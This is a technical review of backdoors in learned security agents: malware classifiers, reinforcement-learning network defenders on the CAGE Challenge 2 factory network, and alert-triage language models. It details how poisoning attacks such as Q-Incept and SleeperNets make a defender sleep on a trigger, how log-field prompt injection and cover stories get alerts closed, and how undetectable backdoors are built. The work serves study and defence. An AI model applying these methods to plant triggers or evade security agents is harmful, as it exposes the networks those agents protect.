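# Hidden triggers in learned security agents: how backdoors work, how they are found, and how network defence agents perform in practice

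## Learned security agents, backdoors and triggers

A learned security agent is a program that protects files, accounts or networks using rules it learned from data or practice, whereas older tools apply rules written by people. A backdoor, which some authors call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into such a program. It stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input, and then the program overlooks an attack or acts for the attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, gives the example of an intrusion detector whose training data an attacker has altered. The attacker can then get past the detector by adding the trigger to their own traffic.

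*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) traces backdoor attacks to 2006 work by Perdisci and colleagues, who used "red herring" inputs to mislead programs that generate signatures for computer worms. Gu and colleagues later applied the idea to modern image classifiers, and from there it spread to nearly every kind of trained model.

### Three kinds of system

A classifier takes in one item, such as a program file or a record of network traffic, and returns a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, is a typical example. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) trained and tested it on 184,103 Windows program files. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one harmless file in a thousand (a false-positive rate of 0.1%), MalConv caught 99.92% of the malware, provided the harmless files came from build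 tools that the training data covered. A classifier only produces the verdict, so another program or a person has to block the file.

A network defence agent observes a whole network and chooses, turn by turn, whether to inspect a machine, clean it or set a trap on it. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly plays through simulated attacks and, after each move, receives a score for how well the defence is going.

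Finally, security teams use language models to triage alerts. A team receives more alerts than its analysts can investigate, so the model decides which to dismiss and which to pass to a person. In the large infrastructure that Canale simulated, earlier filters reduced 422,509 logged events a day to 85 alerts for the language model, and a verdict of "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert. If the model wrongly closes the only alert for an attack, that attack drops out of the analysts' queue. For that reason, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the model as a first gate and treats a missed attack as substantially worse than an unnecessary escalation. Some language-model agents also query tools or run commands, so a fault in one of them can do damage directly.

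### A factory network under attack

Research on defence agents repeatedly uses the simulated network from CAGE Challenge 2, which also serves here to explain the vocabulary. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released the challenge as a public competition on 1 April 2022, with entries due by 11 July. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a small company network that supports a factory and has three subnets, or groups of connected machines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) lists the machines in each. Subnet 1 has five user machines, subnet 2 has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and subnet 3 has three operational machines and the operational server. The factory depends on the operational server.

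The attacker, "red", begins each game with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine. To do harm, it finds the machines on a subnet, finds the services on one of them, exploits a weakness in a service, raises its privileges to root, and then disrupts the operational server, a move called Impact. Red follows one of three fixed scripts. B-line starts with full information about the network and takes the shortest route. Meander starts without knowing the network's layout and tries to gain root on every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise a quiet network.

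The defender, "blue", makes one move per time step. It can sleep, monitor the whole network, analyse one machine in depth, remove malicious programs from a machine, restore a machine to a known safe state, or place one of eight decoys, which are fake services that slow down the attacker, "red". Sleep and Monitor need no target. The other 11 moves each apply to one of 13 machines, which gives 2 + 11 × 13 = 145 possible actions. Remove works only if red has exploited a machine but not yet gained root access. Restore also works after red has gained root access, but it carries a penalty.

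In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the full condition of the network at one moment, including which machines red controls. Blue never sees all of it. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) explains that blue receives an *observation*, a string of bits with a fixed group for each machine, and that simulated office users add false alarms to it. The *action* is the move blue picks from the 145 available. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given an observation. In a trained agent, the policy is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model's weights as large tables of numbers at the model's core.

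After every step blue receives a *reward*, which in this game is never above zero:

reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − C − 10 × I

H is the number of ordinary machines on which red has root, not counting the starting machine, which blue cannot clean. S is the number of servers on which red has root. C is 1 if blue has just used Restore, and I is 1 if red has just used Impact. If red has root on its starting machine, one other user machine, an enterprise server and the operational server, and uses Impact, blue loses 0.1 + 2 + 10 = 12.1 points in that step.

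The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count during training. The learning algorithm multiplies a reward by this factor once for every step that the reward lies in the future. If a Restore loses 1 point now but prevents an Impact that would lose 10 points ten steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the future loss to 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 points, so restoring is worthwhile. A factor of 0.5 reduces it to about 0.01 points, and blue would learn to allow the Impact. The competition scored agents on the undiscounted sum of rewards over games of 30, 50 or 100 steps.

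### What a backdoor changes

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example with a language model. A developer trains the model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their target answers to whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects a user who believes that Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the phrase comes first. A tester can't infer the phrase from the model's ordinary behaviour and would have to guess it. A working backdoor of this kind takes effect on nearly all questions that contain the trigger, while accuracy on the rest stays at about 88%.

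For agents that act, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, define the parts formally. The *trigger* is a function δ that turns an ordinary state s into a marked state δ(s). The *target action* a⁺ is what the attacker wants the agent to do in marked states. The *poisoning rate* β limits the share of training steps into which the attacker may insert the trigger. Two figures then describe the poisoned policy π⁺. The *attack success rate* is the probability of the target action when the trigger is present, averaged over states:

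attack success rate = average over s of π⁺(δ(s), a⁺)

The *benign return* is the agent's expected total reward over a game without the trigger. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a benign return close to a clean agent's, because the owner will check the return when testing the agent before use.

Rathbun and colleagues planted such a backdoor in a CAGE Challenge 2 defender, with Sleep, which does nothing, as the target action. If the trigger appears on the factory network just after red exploits an enterprise server, blue sleeps when it could still use Remove without penalty. One step later red raises its privileges to root, which always succeeds in this simulator after a successful exploit. Remove no longer works, and blue needs Restore, which carries a penalty. If the trigger stays in place, blue keeps sleeping while red moves on to the operational server and repeats Impact,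 which loses blue 10 points each time. The policy still receives signs of intrusion throughout, but maps them to Sleep. Wolk and colleagues reproduce the organisers' figures for a defender that always sleeps: it lost 1,134 points in 100 steps against B-line, while a basic trained defender lost 30.

Attack success rate counts actions and does not measure damage. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a player in the video game Breakout can often stand still for several steps without consequence. A success rate of 100% there therefore means much less than it would on a network. A defender that chooses Sleep does not look suspicious in itself, because Sleep is a sensible action on a quiet network. The trigger can also look unremarkable if it is in-distribution, meaning that it consists of things that occur in ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025)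 argues that such a trigger can evade defences that screen observations for anomalies.

### Evasion, prompt injection and accidental blind spots

A model can miss an attack without having a backdoor. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that it misclassifies despite sound training. Canale used the weights of MalConv to compute padding for malware files. Adding 10 kilobytes of this padding got 16.8% of the files past the classifier, whereas random or harmless padding worked for at most 1%. Reese and colleagues distinguish evasion from backdoors by timing, since an attacker finds an evasive input after training is over, on a network that nobody poisoned, but inserts a backdoor before then. The two can behave almost identically, and some researchers have used evasive patterns as triggers. However, retraining from scratch on clean data with clean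 tools removes a backdoor, while the weakness that evasion exploits will probably return.

Prompt injection affects models that receive instructions and data in the same form. An attacker writes a command, such as "classify this event as benign", into a log field that the model will later read. *TrustJev* (2026) examines the problem using real alerts from nearly ten subsidiaries of one company, where injected text could hide serious incidents or raise the priority of ordinary alerts. The attack does not change the model's weights or need a secret trigger.

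The distinction between prompt injection and evasion is less clear. When Canale added plain commands to log fields, the smaller of two Gemini models closed one case because of them and Gemini 4 closed none. Cover stories, such as a note that a named team had authorised a debugger for an urgent repair, worked much better. An automated attacker that saw only the verdict and could try eight times got the smaller model to close 56% of the cases that it had kept open without the added text. A cover story belongs with evasion because it contains false evidence and no command, even though it arrives through the same field as an injected instruction. Telling a model to treat every field as data does not stop it.

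A model can develop a blind spot in training without any attacker being involved. Reese and colleagues call these blind spots "natural" trojans and give the example of an image model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Canale found a security example in a collection of macOS programs, where the malware happened to be "universal", meaning built for more than one type of processor, and a model that read file headers relied on this. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, was 0.999. It fell to 0.54, little better than random guessing, once the malware was no longer universal. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can use it much as they would use a planted trigger.

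### A hard case: the user called Alice

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to triage security alerts. They wrote artificial alerts, each with a user name, a line about a suspicious process and a label. To 1,000 ordinary alerts they added 100 malicious ones from a user named "Alice", falsely labelled "benign". Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test, which made her name the trigger of a backdoor and dismissal its target action. Versions of the same models trained only on correct labels also unintentionally learned to dismiss some of Alice's malicious alerts, 20% for Llama and 71% for Qwen.

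The clean Qwen model's behaviour is an accidental blind spot, a flaw that nobody planted. It is therefore not a backdoor, however high the figure is. It is also not a prompt injection, because a name carries no instruction. An intruder who noticed the pattern and took over Alice's account would be exploiting the flaw to carry out an evasion attack.

It is unclear whether the blind spot depends on the name Alice, because Karlsen and Eilertsen tested no other. The clean Qwen model scored 86% on their ordinary alerts, but 85% of those alerts were harmless, so a model that always answered "benign" would have scored about the same. The clean model may have tended to dismiss alerts whoever the user was. A simple control would be to run the same alerts under other names and see whether the 71% figure changes. *ToxScreen* (2026) shows why this control matters. In one safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B,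 97% of randomly chosen candidate triggers flipped the verdict, so a high success rate for the planted trigger was not evidence of a backdoor.

Suppose the control does single out Alice. She may be an administrator whose unusual but legitimate tools set off alarms for years, which analysts rightly closed. Or an intruder with her password may have spent months setting off alarms with harmless activity, so that analysts would close those too, in preparation for a real attack. In the second case the behaviour is a backdoor, even though every label in the training data is correct. Reese and colleagues cite *Poison Frogs!*, which describes a related attack on image classifiers in which no single poisoned example looks suspicious. Both histories could produce the same weights, so tests on the model can establish that the name changes the verdict, but finding out why requires records of where the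 training data came from. The owner needs to know the reason to decide whether to look for an intruder, but not to decide whether to deploy the model.

### Points of entry

Attackers can reach a learned agent at several stages, and the access they need differs a great deal.

- Training data: the attacker must be able to add or alter some examples, which can be as indirect as buying an expired web domain that still hosts part of a public dataset.
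- Simulator: the attacker needs write access to the code or settings of the training environment, and can then change what the agent observes or which moves earn reward.
- Software component: the attacker has to get an altered library into the developer's project, and needs no access to the main code.
- Saved weights: the attacker must edit or replace a checkpoint between training and use, or persuade the victim to download a doctored one, and may need no training data at all.
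- Hardware: the attacker must be able to flip bits in the memory of the machine on which the agent runs, typically from another program on that machine.

Vyas demonstrated attacks through saved weights, through memory and through the rollout buffer, a component that holds recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. The memory attack compromised an agent whose training had been entirely clean. Vyas ran all three attacks in simple games and did not test their effect on a network defence agent. Rathbun and colleagues instead assume an attacker who reads whole recorded games and rewrites the stored states, actions and rewards, but cannot touch the simulator's source code.

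Employees may already have several of these kinds of access, as Reese and colleagues stress when discussing insiders. By contrast, an organisation that obtains a finished model from a supplier or a public repository often sees neither the training data nor the pipeline, which is why the IARPA programme focused on inspecting models after training.

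## What theory says about planting and removing backdoors

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants a high attack success rate and an undamaged benign return, but these aims conflict. Researchers have proved when an attacker can achieve both, and what a defender can and cannot do about a model that is already trained. The proofs assume idealised learners and models, so their relevance to a real security agent depends on how closely the agent matches those assumptions.

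### The attacker's two aims

The theory treats the agent's task as a Markov decision process, M, which combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ described earlier with the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The *value* of a policy π in state s, written V(π, s), is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. Rathbun and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding a poisoned policy π⁺ that meets two objectives. The first is to maximise the attack success rate, as defined earlier. The second concerns the policy's value in ordinary states:

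stealth: minimise the average over s of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|

Here π is the policy that the same training would have produced without the attack, and both values are for the original task with no trigger present. The stealth objective is stricter than requiring an unchanged benign return, because it includes every state, even those that test games seldom reach. But it covers only performance, so a policy could satisfy it perfectly and still have weights that a scanner would flag.

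The factory network of CAGE Challenge 2 does not quite fit this framework, which assumes that the agent sees the full state.

### Why tampering with rewards fails

The simplest attack inserts the trigger into some training states and raises the reward for the target action there. Rathbun and colleagues show its limits with a task that offers two actions at the start. The good action earns nothing at once and then 1 point on every later step, for ever. The target action ends the game with nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the good action is worth

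0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99

Rewards in this task normally lie between 0 and 1. The most an attacker can do within that range is give 1 point for the target action and 0 for the good action in the triggered state. The target action is then worth 1 and the good action is still worth 99, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. The same happens at any discount factor above 0.5. TrojDRL, an earlier attack, can also force the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this doesn't help because the action's value stays at 1.

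Without the cap, the attacker can succeed. TrojDRL gives a fixed reward of c for the target action and −c for any other. The target action is then worth c and any other is worth 99 − c, so c must exceed 49.5. The required c grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that a fixed reward can also ruin the attack's stealth. In their example, two routes lead to the finish, and the faster one is better. The slower route passes through more states, which gives more chances to collect the attacker's reward, so the poisoned agent learns to take the slower route.

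The SleeperNets attack avoids both problems by adjusting the reward to the state. It gives 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state. In the two-action task, the good action leads to a state worth 100, so its tampered reward is 0 − 0.99 × 100 = −99. This cancels the discounted future value of 99, so the good action is worth 0 in total and the target action is worth 1. But the training data now contain a reward of −99 in a task whose original rewards never fall below 0.

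A simple check that flags any reward outside the range the task can produce can therefore catch the attack. In the two-action example, it detects both TrojDRL and SleeperNets and never flags a genuine reward. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which disables these attacks even when nobody checks for them. In the video game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues saw the uncapped attacks produce rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. On the factory network, no genuine reward exceeds zero, so any positive one is an error or a sign of tampering. An attacker has more room to use negative rewards there, since a bad step can legitimately lose more than 12 points.

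### Rewriting the recorded experience

Rathbun and colleagues' *inception* attack alters the recorded games from which the agent learns. It takes a moment when the agent made a good move, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded move with the target action. The record keeps the real rewards that followed the good move, and the learner wrongly attributes them to the target action.

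In the two-action task, the target action now appears to lead to the 99 future points and also earns a tampered reward of 1, so in the triggered state it is worth 100, compared with 99 for the good action. The attacker no longer needs a single reward large enough to outweigh all future rewards. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the tampered rewards pass the range check and clipping doesn't change them. In principle, a separate log of executed actions that the attacker can't access would reveal the tampering, because the simulator never executed the recorded action.

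### What the guarantees assume

For both attacks, Rathbun and colleagues prove a theorem about success and one about stealth. They model the tampered training as a new decision process, M′, and study its optimal policies.

- Success: in every triggered state of M′, the target action is the best action.
- Stealth: a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of M′ if and only if it is optimal in the original task M.

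A learner that finds an optimal policy for M′ therefore gives the attacker both results. SleeperNets has a stronger stealth property, because every policy has exactly the same value in ordinary states as before the attack. But it needs unlimited rewards, while the inception theorems are meant to hold within the natural range of rewards.

These guarantees assume that triggered states never occur in the ordinary task and that each corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. In-distribution triggers violate the first assumption, so the same state would need two different best actions. Rathbun and colleagues say that SleeperNets can still work in practice if such states are rare enough during training. The theorems also assume that training reaches an optimal policy, which deep reinforcement learning does not ensure, and that the attacker knows the true value of each action. A real attacker has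 to estimate those values, so measured success rates vary between tasks.

The proof for inception attacks also has a gap, because it drops the cap on the tampered reward "without loss of generality". With the cap restored, the same algebra still shows that the target action is at least as good as any other, but another action can tie with it when rewards are already at their maximum. On the factory network the maximum is zero, which is the normal score when nothing is wrong, so ties could be common. The working version of the attack pushes rewards to the extremes of their range, which makes ties less likely.

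Both attacks require control over the victim's training process. To argue that such control is realistic, the *SleeperNets* paper cites Verizon's count of 5,175 server breaches, though the count does not show how many of the breached servers were used to train agents. An agent that learns from a fixed collection of past records would be an easier target, since the attacker would only have to alter those records.

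### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that in some cases no test can show an organisation that the finished model it buys is free of backdoors. In their scenario, a supplier trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the supplier flip the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, while a white-box tester can also read the weights.

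Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result applies to every classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with the matching public key. The supplier adds a verification routine to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine sets the output. To find a triggering input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Most of cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the routine, so a white-box tester might notice it.

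Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result covers a narrower class, networks with a single hidden layer built by the "random Fourier features" method. The method draws random directions, measures each input along them with a cosine function, and trains only the final layer. A dishonest supplier draws the directions from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the verdict. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography, so even a tester with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell whether the network has a backdoor. But the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-layer networks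 of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

In the white-box construction, the supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demands proof of correct training must therefore also control or verify the randomness. This works if the client specifies the algorithm, but not if the client relies on the supplier's expertise to choose one.

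Further training on clean data is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a layer to any network so that the new network computes the same function, but gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change it. A buyer who finds that further training has no effect might at least become suspicious.

The black-box result applies well to a malware classifier such as MalConv, which accepts files with added bytes. A signature takes up only a few dozen bytes, so a malicious supplier could plausibly sell a detector along with a way past it. A network defence agent's observation is much shorter, and an intruder controls only some of its bits, so a signature would be harder to fit in. The theorems also cover only single verdicts, not how much reward a defender would lose over a whole game. The white-box result doesn't cover deep networks with fully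 trained weights, which most modern agents use. For those networks, testing can't rule out an undetectable backdoor, so a clean scan can't certify a model from an untrusted supplier.

### What poisoned data can hide

Both of these constructions require the attacker to build the model or choose its random numbers. Many attackers can only add mislabelled examples to the training data, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this restricts them. If the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule equally well. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

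Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. An easy rule fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and fired if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggering examples of the easy rule, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor, since the defender's models could recognise the easy rule's triggers even though that rule also depended on a secret.

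The theorem assumes that the defender can read the whole model and already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. It is therefore of little help in finding an unknown backdoor before an attack, and it does not cover removal. Kaneko tried to obtain examples by giving Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion tool, the output that the backdoor produces. For triggers made of one or two text strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. Triggers of three to eight strings required more examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

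The result is more useful after an incident. Karlsen and Eilertsen's "Alice" backdoor took 1,100 training alerts to plant. A defender with the same number of similar alerts, each correctly labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, could in principle reconstruct the rule and search old logs for other alerts the backdoor had suppressed. This would not work against an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues have built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

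### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) adapt a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The three calls use randomised inputs, so the chance that at least one of them fails is at most about 45%. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

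Goldwasser and colleagues also apply the idea to models that predict a number, in cases where the true answer is close to a linear function of n features. To get a trustworthy prediction for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a line with x, gets the suspect model's predictions there, and extrapolates linearly to x. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Each point on its own is equally likely to be any possible input, so corrupting the model near x helps the attacker little. The procedure needs no labelled data and no access to the weights. However, it magnifies ordinary errors. To guarantee a given accuracy at x, the model must be 20n times as accurate on most inputs, or 1,000 times for 50 features. The attacker can still control the prediction within the remaining margin of error. For polynomials, the magnification is much greater.

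A defender can also construct an entire clean model when inputs are strings of bits and the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of bits matter, then estimates the weight of each combination from trusted labelled data. The resulting model is almost independent of which accurate model the supplier delivered, so any backdoor is lost.

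Older smoothing-based defences also query the model at random points, but only near the given input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

None of the guarantees for removal applies to a typical security agent. They require uniformly distributed inputs, but program files and network logs are highly structured. There is also no known reason to think that maliciousness is nearly linear in their features. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, without restrictions on the data, removal through queries cannot in general be more efficient than learning from scratch, so an owner with enough trusted data may as well train a new model.

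### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which. It can read the function's full description and evaluate it on other inputs.

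With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to d × ε, and never less than one half. If d is 1,000, the defender can be confident only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 1,000. The defender trains new models on small samples labelled by the suspect function, then takes a vote of their outputs on the input. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the samples rarely include a tampered input, so the new models reproduce the original behaviour and disagree with f\* on the trigger.

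The voting procedure in the proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence is faster still. It counts the branches the input passes through and raises an alarm if there are unusually many, because a special case for a rare input has to lie deep in the tree. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing through 30 or more branches.

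Efficient defence is impossible for general circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated so thoroughly that any two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. Under these two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide the backdoor so well that any efficient defender does barely better than chance. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient general method can protect all of them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but a malicious supplier could use other methods.

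Someone attacking a real network would also choose the trigger. The game forbids this because it would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert. Another problem arises when the trigger occurs naturally. If it appears in one observation in 100 and changes the action each time, ε is at least 0.01, and the voting defence loses its guarantee for all but very simple policies. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying defenders who know more about how the model was made, since anyone with the original key used to build their own hidden trigger could easily spot it. For a security agent, the nearest equivalents are its training data and training logs, if its owner has them.

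## Experiments that backdoor reinforcement-learning agents

The theorems assume an optimal policy, which real training rarely reaches, so only experiments can show how reliably a poisoned agent responds to its trigger. The most direct evidence about network defence comes from Rathbun and colleagues, who attacked agents learning to defend the factory network of CAGE Challenge 2. They used Q-Incept, the working version of their inception attack, to make the agents choose the Sleep action when the trigger appeared. When they poisoned 1% of the training steps, the trained agents chose Sleep in 93.21% of triggered states.

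### A defender that learns to sleep

Rathbun and colleagues trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that changes the policy a little after each batch of games. Q-Incept alters the records of those games before PPO learns from them. The attacker trains a second network to estimate how much future reward each move brings, and gives every recorded move a score:

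score = estimated value of the move − average estimated value of the agent's moves

The attack tends to choose steps with very high or very low scores and adds the trigger to them. If the recorded move was good, the attack replaces it with Sleep and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. If the move was bad, the attack keeps it and sets the reward to the lowest seen so far. In triggered states, Sleep therefore appears to earn high rewards and every other move appears to earn low ones.

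At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack tampers with about one step in a 100-step game. By the end of training, Q-Incept was replacing the recorded move in about 87% of the steps it poisoned on the factory network, compared with roughly half in other tasks. A version of the attack that didn't replace moves never succeeded more than 5% of the time.

For each setting, Rathbun and colleagues trained agents from five random starting points and averaged the results over 100 games. They also tested two older attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets. All three attacks had to keep their rewards within the range already seen in training, which removes most of the older attacks' power. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, with the benign return in brackets. Unpoisoned agents averaged a return of −45.17.

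| Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.61% (−44.19) | 0.00% (−57.82) | 0.00% (−39.28) |
| 1% | 93.21% (−45.49) | 0.06% (−50.18) | 5.64% (−53.11) |
| 1.5% | 100% (−50.98) | 0.54% (−41.44) | 2.24% (−52.77) |
| 2% | 98.62% (−49.41) | 1.86% (−50.67) | 5.11% (−64.41) |

An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different Q-Incept figures for the 0.5% rate, with a success rate of 30.06% and a return of −48.64.

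The failed attacks serve as a control. At the 0.5% rate, agents subjected to them never chose Sleep in a triggered state, so defenders trained on this network evidently don't choose it by default. The 93% figure must therefore come from the poisoning. The comparison doesn't show what TrojDRL or SleeperNets would achieve on this network if its owner neither checked nor clipped rewards.

The average of 93.21% has a standard deviation of 15.13 points. If that describes the spread among the five agents, one agent probably accounts for most of the shortfall, since four agents at 100% and one at about 66% would give almost exactly these figures. An attacker usually gets to poison one agent, and might get one in which the backdoor works less reliably. An intruder also often needs the defender to stay passive for many steps, which magnifies the difference between 31% and 93%. If each step were independent,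 a 93% rate would produce ten Sleep moves in a row about half the time, and a 31% rate about once in 140,000 attempts.

Benign return hardly changed at the 1% rate, falling from −45.17 to −45.49. However, the standard deviation was 15.65 for unpoisoned agents and 8.04 for poisoned ones. With five agents in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of 10 points, which is what blue loses each time red uses Impact. Returns also varied widely when attacks failed, ranging from −39.28 to −64.41 for TrojDRL. This noise helps the attacker, because an owner who trains a single agent and sees a return of −50 has no reason to suspect poisoning.

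The simulator adds another source of error. *CybORG++* (2024), which describes a repaired version of the CAGE 2 software, reports that only some types of exploit reliably affected blue's reward in the original. Rathbun and colleagues cite Kiely and colleagues' description of the original challenge, so their returns may miss some of the damage that red did. They also report no returns for games in which the trigger was present. The experiment shows that the agent sleeps when the trigger appears, but the harm to the factory is inferred from the rules of the game.

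### The trigger was an extra input

The appendix lists the trigger for the factory network as a "Boolean indicator", a single true-or-false value added to what the agent observes. The indicator doesn't correspond to anything on the network. An intruder who scans machines, exploits services and raises privileges can change the bits that describe those machines, but none of these actions would set the indicator to true.

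To set the indicator, the attacker would need to control the software that assembles the agent's observations. That software belongs to the defender, and someone who controlled it could probably hide an intrusion from the agent without any backdoor, by reporting that every machine is clean. The indicator would also be visible to anyone who compared the agent's inputs with the documentation. It is a reasonable choice for comparing training attacks, because it separates triggered states from ordinary ones perfectly, as the theorems require. But experiments that use it provide little evidence about whether a real intruder could activate the backdoor.

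An intruder could only produce a trigger made of events that the agent already observes, such as a particular combination of alerts. That combination may also occur by chance, especially since the simulated office users in CAGE 2 generate false alarms. The agent would then sometimes see the trigger in unaltered records where Sleep was a bad move, which would weaken the association between the trigger and Sleep.

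Success can also depend heavily on which input in the observation carries the trigger. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied this input and the value the trigger gave it. Both the attack success rate and normal performance fluctuated widely, and some combinations failed completely. They then chose the input with the most influence on the policy, as measured by the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and measures how much each member contributes to a group's result. With PPO, the attack success rate reached 99.94% on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and 98.33% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An intruder on a network has less choice of input, because the most influential one may describe a machine the intruder can't reach yet.

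The timing of the poisoning also matters. When Li and colleagues poisoned Hopper from the start of training, the agent learned the backdoor quickly but never learned to hop. They had to wait until its normal performance had levelled off. Q-Incept also waits, leaving the first 4% of training on the factory network unpoisoned so that the attacker's value estimates can settle.

### Why the factory network was hard to poison

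Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept on seven tasks. At the higher of the two poisoning rates in their main comparison, the attack reached 100% success on all but two, the factory network and Highway Merge. In Highway Merge, a simple driving task, it reached 61.60% after poisoning 10% of the steps. In the video game Q\*bert, by contrast, poisoning 0.03% of the steps was enough for 98.3% success, about a thirtieth of the rate that the factory network required.

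They offer two guesses about the factory network, where they say the reasons are less clear than for Highway Merge. The first is that CAGE 2 has 145 possible actions, so an agent tries each one less often in any given state. The second is that Sleep, the action of doing nothing, is a poor move in every situation on this network. The agents avoided Sleep completely under the failed attacks, which fits the second guess, but separating the two would require a run with a different target action.

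The range of rewards may also contribute. In Highway Merge all rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. In the factory network rewards never exceed zero, so the attacker can punish other moves but can't offer a bonus for Sleep.

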